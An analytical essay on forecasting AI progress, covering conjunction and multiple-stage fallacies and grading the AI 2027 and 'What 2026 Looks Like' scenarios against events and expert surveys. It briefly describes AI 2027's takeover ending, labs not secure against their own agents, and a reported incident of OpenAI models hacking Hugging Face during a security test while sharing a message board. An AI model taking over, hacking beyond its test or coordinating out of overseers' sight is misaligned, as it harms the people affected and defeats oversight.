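Detail can also inflate an estimate without adding anything that has to happen. "Death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" is the same event as "death in an accident", but people tend to judge the longer description more probable. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain strength of evidence, or support, in a person's mind. If *s* is the support, the judged probability of description A against its alternative B is

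P(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Listing the ways A could happen, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, increases *s*(A) and so raises the estimate, while unpacking B lowers it. Estimates for two complementary descriptions still add up to 100%, but estimates for three or more outcomes can add up to more. Suppose a country has three possible futures, and each has a support of 4 when someone describes it. When a person considers one of them, the person lumps the other two together as "something else", with a combined support of 6 instead of 8. Each future then gets 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 40%, and the total is 120%.

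In his book *Expert Political Judgment*, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock reported an even larger excess among experts. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the finding on Econlib (2006). Tetlock asked experts to work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Consultants sell such exercises as a cure for overconfidence, since imagining other futures should make people less sure of the one they expect. The experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Anyone who bet on every outcome at those odds would pay $158 to get back $100.

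The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. The exercise did most harm to "foxes" who specialised in the country concerned, presumably because they knew enough to find every path to a break-up plausible. "Foxes" is Tetlock's term for open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas. They usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory, but here the hedgehogs' habit of scoffing at odd possibilities protected them.

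A later experiment, with Tetlock among its researchers, suggests that the damage is avoidable. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to three groups in the tournament's first year, 2011–12. One group had no training. Another spent about 45 minutes learning to imagine new futures and consider more possibilities, and was warned against incoherent scenarios and probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The third spent the same time learning about probability, including how to consider how often similar events had happened before. Forecasters with scenario training did better than those with no training, but those with probability training did best.

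The differences were modest. In the first week of a question, forecasters who worked alone had average Brier scores of 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. (The tournament counted the errors on every outcome, so its scale runs from 0 to 2.) In the middle weeks, those with scenario training did no better than those without training. Because the course combined several lessons, the experiment cannot show whether the warning about totals caused the improvement, but it does show that practice in imagining futures need not make forecasts worse.

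Granger Morgan and David Keith applied the psychological findings to energy policy in 2008. Analysts who project energy use and carbon emissions decades ahead often write several plausible storylines, usually without probabilities, to show how uncertain the future is. Morgan and Keith argued that this tends to have the opposite effect, because each added detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes it harder to think of other ways to reach the same level of emissions. Schweizer's report on energy research cites them on overconfidence, the tendency to give too little weight to the extremes of a range. In his talk *Needed*, Morgan (2013) also asked why people keep making forecasts without stating any uncertainty when such forecasts are often close to meaningless.

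Tetlock's experts gave their scenarios too much probability in total, while Morgan and Keith feared that planners would consider too narrow a range. Both problems can occur together because people give too much weight to whatever has been described in detail, so a planner with only four storylines will neglect everything outside them. Planners also usually need the probability of an outcome by any route. A government deciding how well to protect AI companies from espionage needs to know how likely anyone is to steal an advanced model, and a vivid story about one theft by one country is a poor guide to that.

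### Marcus's case against AI 2027

Yudkowsky applied the conjunction rule to stories about the future long before Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*. In his essay *Burdensome Details*, he imagines a futurist who predicts an arms race involving China, and asks how the futurist knows it will be China. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint about *AI 2027* in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company as it builds increasingly capable AI systems, from Agent-1 to Agent-5. In the darker of its two endings, the AI takes over and humanity dies out. Marcus calls the scenario "a house of improbable longshots" and compares its appeal to the errors that Tversky and Kahneman found.

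To show how quickly the odds shrink, Marcus supposes that the story needs eight independent events, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight happening is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. He concludes that the chance of the final scene, in which human-like pets have replaced people, is "indistinguishable from zero".

He also argues that the delays would add up, because if useful AI researchers do not arrive by the end of 2025, every later event in the story has to move back. There is good reason to take this seriously even without his 5% figures, since projects can run over schedule by much more than they can finish early. Suppose that each of five research stages most often takes six months, but sometimes takes much longer, so that the average is ten. A writer who picks the most common length for each stage will end the story after two and a half years, although the average total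 is more than four. Kokotajlo and his co-authors built their story by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly come next, so their method is open to this error.

Marcus also complains that the story gives no estimate of how likely other scenarios are and barely explains how each system leads to the next. Without that explanation, readers have little basis for judging whether Agent-3 is likely once Agent-2 exists. He praises an appendix on when AI might surpass the best human programmers, but notes that its forecasters were much less certain than the main text suggests. All of them allowed that it might happen much later than 2027, possibly after 2050, and only one gave it even a 50% chance by 2027. A story has to give each event a date, so readers who skip the appendix won't see how wide the range was.

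### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of separate stages can also make an event look far too unlikely. Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such events, implied about 75%.

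Yudkowsky allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August 2015, and objects mainly to the figures for the later stages. Those should have been Trump's chances given that he had already won several contests, when the reasons for expecting him to lose would have looked much weaker. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this rule find it hard to change their minds enough in response to a success they have only imagined.

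An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a certain kind of AI progress is easy and an 80% chance that it is hard. If it is easy, each of five steps has a 90% chance of happening. If it is hard, each has a 20% chance. Without knowing which is true, we would give any single step a 34% chance, and multiplying five of those chances together gives about 0.5% for all five steps. The correct probability is about 12%, because all five are likely to happen if progress is easy. Once the first four steps have happened, the fifth has an 89% chance.

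Yudkowsky identifies two further faults. First, a list of stages may omit other routes to the same result or include an unnecessary stage. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, points out that Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the convention fight listed as the sixth. Second, people dislike giving probabilities near 0% or 100%. If ten steps each have a 95% chance but a cautious forecaster gives each 85%, the estimate for the whole drops from about 60% to 20%. A sceptic can push the estimate as low as they like by dividing the event into more steps.

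The formula for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and the errors come from the numbers people put into it. Yudkowsky therefore went too far when he advised against the method altogether and called it "a doomed methodology", as Arbital quotes him. His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also asked for more examples of how the method had performed before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in Tetlock's forecasting project recalled that its top forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

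Another commenter showed why Kaufman's answer might not be enough. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that a body would be well frozen and stay frozen. If that did happen, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the odds of almost every later step. Kaufman would have had to think through effects like this for about thirty steps.

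The LessWrong post *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) extends the criticism to AI, claiming that stage-by-stage estimates of an AI takeover are systematically too low. But Tversky and Kahneman report that people generally overestimate the probability that several things will all happen, so judging a whole story at once tends to give an estimate that is too high. Listing many separate routes to a disaster can also inflate the estimate. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one occurs, so a forecaster who is unwilling to go as low as 1% for any route will find almost any disaster likely. If the stage-by-stage and whole-story estimates are far apart, the forecaster should find out which step accounts for the gap.

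Yudkowsky's argument refutes Marcus's figure of one in 26 billion. The eight events are not independent, because a system that is great at AI research would make its successor more likely. For instance, OpenAI's report that GPT-5.3-Codex helped create itself is a reason to raise the odds of the next step. If the first of Marcus's events has a 5% chance and each later one has a 50% chance given those before it, the chance of all eight is about 0.04%. That is ten million times his figure, but the exact story is still unlikely. The better arithmetic also does not address the delays or the missing explanations.

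### Exactly true and nearly true

Every detailed story about the coming years is unlikely to be exactly true, including one in which AI progress stalls, so this is no reason to prefer one story to another. Tversky and Kahneman describe a good forecast as a compromise between a single value, which is sure to be wrong, and a range so wide that it is useless. They note that "inflation will be between 6% and 9%" may be a more valuable forecast than "between 3% and 12%", although it is more likely to fail. People who prefer a detailed scenario may be right that it is more informative, and are mistaken only if they conclude that it is therefore more probable.

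What usually matters is whether events will be close to the story. If a story has ten separate details and each has the same chance of being right, regardless of the others, the chances are:

| Chance of each detail | All ten right | At least eight right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% |
| 95% | 60% | 99% |

If each detail in a long story is 80% likely to be right, the story will almost certainly contain a mistake but will probably still be mostly right. Kokotajlo makes a modest version of this defence in an interview, Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He had used the same method in a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and says he never expected everything in it to happen. Reality turned out closer to the story than he had expected.

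This is a good answer to the complaint that a scenario is improbable simply because it is specific, but a weaker one when the events form a chain, as they do in *AI 2027*. A wrong guess about which country joins a race may change little, but if AI never becomes good at AI research, most of the later events in that story will not happen either. Events can also happen later than predicted, which is a different kind of error. Marcus sometimes says that one missed step would make the whole scenario fail and sometimes that it would only delay the events. If a takeover happened in 2033, the story would have been nearly right, and the takeover would matter far more to most readers than the wrong date.

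The defence also works only if an author states beforehand what would count as close. For *AI 2027*, one reader might choose the automation of AI research as the test, another the race between the United States and China, and a third the loss of human control. These have very different probabilities, and an author who picks among them afterwards can call almost any outcome a near miss. Marcus's demand for probabilities is strongest here, since readers would learn much more from a probability for each of these broader claims than from one for the exact story.

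### What the writer learns

Kokotajlo accepts the conjunction rule. He tells Collier that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims, and that each layer of speculation lowers the probability further. He regards stories as a complement to numerical forecasts, and thinks the benefits of stories come largely from the work of writing them.

One benefit of writing out a scenario is that the writer may discover that two of its parts are incompatible. Someone can believe in an outcome for years and notice the conflict only when they try to write the scene that connects those parts and can't make any version work. Kokotajlo says the opposite also happens, and a future that sounded crazy can come to seem plausible once every step makes sense.

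A plot hole that nobody can fix is a good reason to lower an estimate. The feeling that each step makes sense is a weaker reason to raise one, because Tetlock's experts had the same feeling when their probabilities rose to a total of 158%. An increase is justified if the writer had thought that some step was impossible and has now found a way for it to happen. Tversky and Kahneman accept using scenarios to establish that something is feasible, but warn against using them as the main tool for judging how probable it is. A writer who also wants to judge probability should put the same effort into stories with other endings, and then check that the probabilities add up to 100%.

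Writing a scenario does not reveal every gap in it, either. Kokotajlo's 2021 story had AI assistants playing video games with their users by 2026, because developers already knew how to train AI to play. He wrote a coherent scene without working out the cost, and now says he should have done some rough sums. Processing the images from a game is very expensive, and the feature would bring in little extra money.

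Stories can also clarify what people mean. Kokotajlo observes that people talk past each other with abstractions such as "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff". If each person writes down what happens month by month, the others can see which of the competing definitions that person has in mind. This helps even if none of the stories comes true, so the conjunction rule is not an objection to using stories this way.

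Writing a story can raise questions nobody has asked, and this is the benefit Kokotajlo illustrates best. In the later years of the scenario in his 2021 essay, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots. He had to describe what they talked about, and realised that many would ask the chatbots whether they had feelings, what they wanted and what they thought about politics. The companies would then have to decide which answers to train into them. He called the topic "chatbot class consciousness", after the Marxist idea of a class that becomes aware of its position in society. It covers how chatbots describe themselves and their place in the world, and the common story about this that develops among chatbots and people. He says he thought of the question only because he had reached that point in the scenario.

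His answer was partly right. He predicted that companies would first train chatbots to deny having feelings, and that competition for customers would later favour more interesting replies. The flat denials did come first, and they did not last. But Collier suggested that Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI had chosen their chatbots' personalities out of conviction, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. He also did not foresee that people would post strange conversations online and that these would become training data for later models. The question was still worth asking in 2021. It depended on only two of the story's many assumptions: that very large numbers of people would talk to chatbots, and that companies would control what the chatbots said about themselves.

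## How the detailed AI scenarios have fared

Enough time has passed to compare both of Kokotajlo's scenarios with events. *What 2026 Looks Like*, from August 2021, ends in 2026, and *AI 2027* has reached its twentieth month. Both came from the same method, so their hits and misses are also evidence about that method. On the whole, both were more accurate about what AI systems would be able to do than about how companies, governments and voters would respond.

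### What 2026 Looks Like

The essay predicted that text-prediction programs would become chatbots, which would then learn to write notes to themselves before answering. By 2025 they would become agents that could browse the internet and work for long periods on their own, and useful AI assistants would follow in 2026. All of this happened in that order and close to the predicted years, although developers now use other names for some of it. The essay also predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer before they answered, which is a fair description of reasoning models.

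Kokotajlo told Collier that he took the technology of 2021 and asked what the obvious next step was, and that he was partly lucky with the exact years. He estimated the money involved by extending a trend. Models had been growing quickly, so he expected training costs to pass $100 million and revenue in 2023 to cover them. By the end of that year, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $2 billion. His story had hundreds of millions of chatbot users, and more than a billion people now use AI. He also foresaw the conflict between the United States and China over chips, though he put it in 2024 and it began in 2022.

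Kokotajlo expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but almost all the new chip factories were late and the shortage got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory. Collier made the common criticism that people who expect rapid AI progress underestimate how long it takes to build things. Kokotajlo replied that he had, if anything, underestimated how far AI would spread through society. His reply doesn't address construction times, though one wrong forecast about factories isn't enough to show a general tendency to underestimate them.

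Kokotajlo was right that capable agents would appear in 2025 but wrong about how developers would make them. He expected developers to combine language models with the game-playing AI of the 2010s, and used Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as his example. They did turn to reinforcement learning, but with mathematics problems, programming tasks and web research instead of games. Someone who checked only whether the agents existed would miss this error, but a company that had relied on his account to build its research around games would have wasted its money.

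His largest miss was political. In 2021, as he saw it, many technology companies were openly on the left and used their moderation decisions to influence public debate. He assumed that they would continue, that AI would make this more effective, and that people who disliked it would set up their own online spaces. He predicted that Western liberals and conservatives would be using separate sets of technology by 2026. Instead, the companies largely stopped using moderation this way, some of them came to support Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter, which still has plenty of left-wing users.

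Kokotajlo took people's reactions into account and included a backlash in his story. His political forecast failed because it started from a trend in the politics of a few companies, and that trend reversed. His technical forecast was less likely to fail because each step required only a modest extension of the previous one, and several companies were competing to take it.

It is unclear how wrong this prediction was. The separate internets clearly do not exist, but the effect of AI propaganda is hard to measure because people who run networks of automated accounts don't publish their results. Kokotajlo thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted or close to nothing.

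### The story in AI 2027

Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The scenario follows one main chain of cause and effect. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds the largest data centres in the world and uses them to train AI that is especially good at AI research, which helps to build its successor more quickly. Around the start of 2027 AI can do all of the company's programming, and by the end of that year the same loop has produced superintelligence. The politics follow from the technology. China pools its AI projects in mid-2026 to catch up, the American government becomes more involved with OpenBrain, and the public knows far less than it should. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the leaders slow down and one in which they race on and lose control.

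Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later clarified in *AI 2027* that 2027 was the single most likely year for the AI in their scenario to arrive, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance, were later. The medians can be later than the most likely year because the AI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post at the launch, explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept the original date because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. The post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five of the futures they considered would be slower. Events that lag somewhat behind the story would therefore be consistent with the team's expectations.

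### The authors' grades for 2025

The authors checked their predictions for 2025 early the following year, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction they estimated a pace of progress. If the story has a quantity reaching some level after ten months and it really takes twenty, the pace is 50%. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
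|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench score was 72% when the story began and rose by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted 13. Respondents to a separate survey were also too optimistic. They predicted a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%.

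AI has also sped up AI research less than the scenario predicted, and this matters more because the whole plot depends on it. The authors call this effect "uplift". If AI lets a company do two months of research in one, the uplift is 2. The authors had assumed that AI was already giving a noticeable boost in April 2025, but later decided that this was too high. Their estimate for the end of the year was about what they had originally assumed for the start, so much of the apparent delay came from a wrong starting value.

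The estimate of the overall pace depends on how the numerical predictions are combined. Grouping them into categories and then combining the categories gave a pace between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The second method gave higher figures because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which was growing mostly on schedule.

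An invented example shows how much the method of averaging can matter. Suppose the seven computing predictions average a pace of 95% and the other eight average 57%. The mean of all fifteen is about 75%. If the eight belong to four other categories, each also averaging 57%, the mean of the five category averages is only about 65%.

The authors reasonably prefer the lower figure, because they are most unsure about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and seven predictions about the amount of computing power provide little evidence about that. They also judged most of the story's non-numerical claims to be on schedule. As predicted, companies advertised agents that could place orders and make bookings, few people used them, and more specialised programming agents became a large business.

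### From a pace to a date

A pace can be turned into a new forecast. If an event comes *t* months after the start of the story and events move at a constant fraction *r* of the predicted pace, it will really happen *t*/*r* months after the start. The story begins in April 2025. Full automation of programming comes about 21 months later, in January 2027, and superintelligence about 32 months later, in December 2027. With *r* = 0.65, the 21 months become 32 and the 32 become 49, so the takeoff lasts from late 2027 to mid-2029. The other averages give different dates:

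| Pace | Programming fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |

The choice of average alone shifts the predicted date of superintelligence by almost a year and a half. More importantly, every row depends on the assumption that the scenario has the right path and only the wrong speed, so the method can never predict that something won't happen. If AI got stuck in 2028, good at programming but unable to choose worthwhile research projects, the figures for 2025 would be the same and the formula would still give a date for superintelligence.

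The authors describe a step in which the forecaster checks whether events are roughly on track or going in a different direction entirely, but they give no rule for telling these apart, and the individual results varied in pace. Revenue was ahead, company valuations were behind, and the leading company had almost no lead. A constant pace also requires the causes of progress to keep growing as they have so far. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and when they allowed for this, they projected a takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

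In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and put the pace at roughly 70–90%. Some of the change may come from the method, since the project had dropped old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had turned out badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly turned out well.

The August review was harsher on the politics, calling the story's section on mid-2026 more of a miss. It found no sign that China had merged its AI projects or prioritized acquiring chips. In the story, OpenBrain was secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees by then, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure against their own AI agents. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how prominent AI would be in the public mind, as the survey chosen to measure this showed no increase.

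### What other people found

Outsiders have mostly arrived at similar figures for the pace. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader's review of the predictions for mid-2025, found that everything due by August had essentially happened by the end of September. The review describes the delay as "weeks, not months", but the predictions looked only about five months ahead. If something due after five months takes six, it has happened at 83% of the predicted pace, which is within the range the authors later gave.

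Johannes Haus, a consultant with no connection to the authors, runs a public tracker that split the story into 53 predictions. In spring 2026 he counted 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and 9 could not yet be tested. The 27 predictions that were confirmed, ahead or on track make up 51% of the list but 87% of the 31 with a definite grade, so supporters and critics could each quote an accurate figure. The tracker later grew to 66 items. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a December article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Haus put the pace at about 70% until a few weeks earlier. This confirmation is only partly independent, because he uses the authors' grades as one of his reference points.

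FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied the most cautious forecast in the research behind *AI 2027*. A year later, its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) listed parallels between the story and real events that its forecasters had once found far-fetched. In the story, the American defence department starts hiring the leading AI company directly, and officials later push aside employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The following February, the defence secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop certain limits on the use of its models. The resemblance is loose, because officials in the story sideline only a few employees and the government stays on close terms with the company.

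An event that only loosely matches a scenario can also look early or late, depending on which passage it is compared with. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, an ability that emerged from general improvements in programming and reasoning. FutureSearch compares this with a passage set in late 2025, in which training Agent-1 to write code also makes it a good hacker. By that comparison Mythos was a few months late. Haus compared it with Agent-2, the story's model for early 2027, and counted it as about a year early.

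FutureSearch acknowledges that a story is hard to score because nobody can measure how many of its details were right or how close they came. The company brought its own forecast for AI that surpasses the best human programmers forward by only one year, from 2032 to 2031. It also treated the lack of news from China as evidence against the country's large role in the story. The one-year change seems about right, since any list of parallels is bound to be selective.

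Like the authors, *MIT Technology Review* found that the story had predicted technology better than society. The story was largely correct about AI companies' revenue, spending on data centres, electricity use, programming and hacking. But it wrongly predicted a 30% rise in the stock market and a march of 10,000 people against AI in Washington. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, observed that the promised productivity gains had not appeared either. The story was partly right about politics, as opponents of AI had grown stronger and measures against data centres did well in the midterm elections.

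### The acceleration of late 2026

In November 2026 METR published an estimate that bears on the story's central loop. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The story has AI speeding up research by 1.9 times at the end of 2026, but that figure covers only software. The 1.7 also covers progress from more computing power, so it represents the larger acceleration.

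The result surprised the authors. Less than three months earlier, their mathematical model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group. The 2025 story was more accurate on this point than the 2026 model. The result is also hard to reconcile with a constant pace, because uplift was well behind schedule in February and ahead of schedule nine months later.

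The evidence is less firm than these figures suggest. An acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR relied heavily on information from Anthropic, much of which was redacted or consisted of staff estimates. People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In an earlier randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Too few programmers were willing to work without AI in a later trial, which suggests the tools had become more useful but also makes the gain harder to measure.

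The authors' forecasts have changed considerably. During 2025 Kokotajlo pushed his median forecast for a fully automated programmer back to late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, partly because the length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every four months. On 10 November all the authors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

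Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and thought many of them were catching up with evidence they should have considered months before. A forecast that moves a year or two later and then back within twenty months depends heavily on the latest measurements, which is a reason to treat the November dates as provisional too.

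Other data from the same month suggest the opposite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared *AI 2027*'s curve for the length of task AI can complete with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the curve predicts tasks more than 100 times as long as those AI completed in the companies' own research. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the curve between June and October.

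On METR's benchmark, by contrast, the forecasters had found AI to be almost exactly on schedule, at 104% of the pace they intended. The graph they originally published contained an error, and AI was at only 66% of the pace it showed. Naam's ratios may partly reflect that error, but it is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap. His comparison mainly shows that AI manages much longer tasks on a tidy benchmark than in ordinary research. That weakens the story's assumption that high benchmark scores will lead to automated research, although METR's estimate suggests that AI can speed up research considerably even if it can't do long projects alone.

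### Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, covers many of the same topics. Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that the American government would take over its development. A scorecard in the comments on *How did Leo do*, a March 2026 evaluation of the essay, lists three of the essay's predictions as on track: the growth of AI's abilities, the gains in computing power and algorithms, and the surge in investment. AGI by 2027 and a government project remained open.

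The scorecard marks one prediction as wrong. Aschenbrenner expected open models, which anyone can download and run, to fade as the leading companies kept their best methods secret. Chinese open models such as DeepSeek V4 were instead about three to six months behind the best closed ones. Some readers objected to the grade because closed models still lead, but the size of the lead matters for Aschenbrenner's purpose. He wanted America to lock down its AI secrets to keep a lasting advantage, and a lead of a few months would be a much smaller advantage. His error resembles those in *AI 2027*, since he was right about the technology's growth but wrong about how competitors would respond to it.

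### Who does the grading

*AI 2027* has graded itself more openly than most forecasters do. It published its calculations, preferred the less flattering average and named its largest errors. But many of the grades depend on its own interpretation of what a sentence meant. One sentence predicted that developers would "frequently" update their models, and a reader of the first review complained that it never specified how often. The reader had expected daily or weekly retraining and would have given a B or B-minus. *AI 2027* counted the prediction as correct because companies were releasing models more often.

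The same reader asked how the authors could grade the leading company's head start without naming the leader, when different companies were ahead at different things. Another passage describes how companies write rules for their models' behaviour and train the models to follow them. The authors admit that companies were already doing this when the passage was published. Counting such items as successes makes a forecaster look better than they are.

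Whether a scenario's grade should include public awareness of AI depends on the purpose of the grade. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a co-author suggested that it should perhaps have been left out, because the speed of AI progress does not depend on whether the public has noticed. That is a good reason to leave it out when calculating when superintelligence will arrive, but not when grading the story, which also describes how society reacts.

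The authors had also wondered whether the survey was a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. A commenter replied that people who work on AI mostly meet others who follow it. The commenter thought most of the public had either not heard about or dismissed as hype a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face during a security test. The models had by then spent months sharing what Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* calls a de facto message board. The author agreed that readers should trust the survey over the authors' impressions.

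People also tend to re-examine the old forecasts that turned out well. If 100 people write stories about the next five years, and each has an independent 1% chance of coming close by luck, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. That story will probably become famous, and few people will reread the others. *What 2026 Looks Like* may have benefited from this, although it got a series of connected steps right rather than making one lucky guess. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out.

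Grading many forecasters over the same period avoids the problem. Todd (2026) did this for the eighteen months to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. So *AI 2027* was closer to what happened than the cautious forecasts that many people considered more sensible. But when progress beats most expectations, anyone who predicted rapid progress will look good, whatever their reasons. Only a period of disappointing progress would show which of the optimists can also recognise a slowdown.

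The part of the story that can be checked so far is also the easier part to predict. Kokotajlo told Collier that his 2021 essay had to foresee only the steps from text predictors to agents. *AI 2027* adds large organisations of AI agents, systems that keep learning while they work, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology could accept nearly everything in the scenario up to the end of 2026. METR's estimate is the first substantial evidence about the later part, and it concerns only the start of the loop.

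Further evidence may be harder to get. In the story, most of the decisive events of 2027 happen inside one company. *MIT Technology Review* warns that AI companies may stop releasing their best models if they come to value them more as research tools than as products, in which case its December check could be the last outsiders can make.

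## Whether numerical forecasts do better than stories

A date or a probability leaves readers much less to argue about than a detailed scenario, where they can dispute which parts matter and how close is close enough. It also has no plot to make it seem more likely than it is. Researchers have collected such forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and computer models for long enough to see how some turned out. Many were as wrong as the stories, and the answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

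### Surveys of experts

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions, made over the previous six decades, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander describes a similar pattern called Platt's law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Thirty years is soon enough to interest an audience but far enough off that nobody asks which current research could produce the breakthrough. Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, looked for this pattern in two surveys by the researcher Katja Grace.

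In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay. Alexander graded their median answers in 2023 and found that they had placed six milestones too early and six too late. They had correctly predicted that AI would write a passable history essay in 2023.

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and mostly different researchers. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median answer and none came later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of success so soon. Some of the nine had already happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten poker champions in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey, met five more milestones that they had placed between four and ten years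 away.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable and added it to the current year. If they had used the same number in 2022 as in 2016, their dates would have been six years later, and if they had stuck to their earlier dates, nothing would have changed. The median milestone moved three years later. A habit of answering "about six years" for moderately hard tasks produced good forecasts in 2016, when the tasks really were about six years away, but poor ones in 2022.

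Mathematics was an exception. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. Their forecast for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, moved from 2051 to 2027. Alexander could not yet grade the theorem milestone in 2023. AI had reached it by 2026, so the 2016 forecast was at least 40 years too late and the 2022 forecast at least 11. The 2016 survey's balanced record therefore depended partly on when he graded it.

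### One survey, two dates

Grace also asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other came after a series of questions about particular occupations. It was about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Alexander gives the median answers for 2016, and the later ones come from Sarma and colleagues:

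| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The answers put full automation, in Grace's sense, later than high-level machine intelligence, which is the wrong order. Every occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every occupation. Full automation therefore cannot come later, just as two events together cannot be more probable than one of them.

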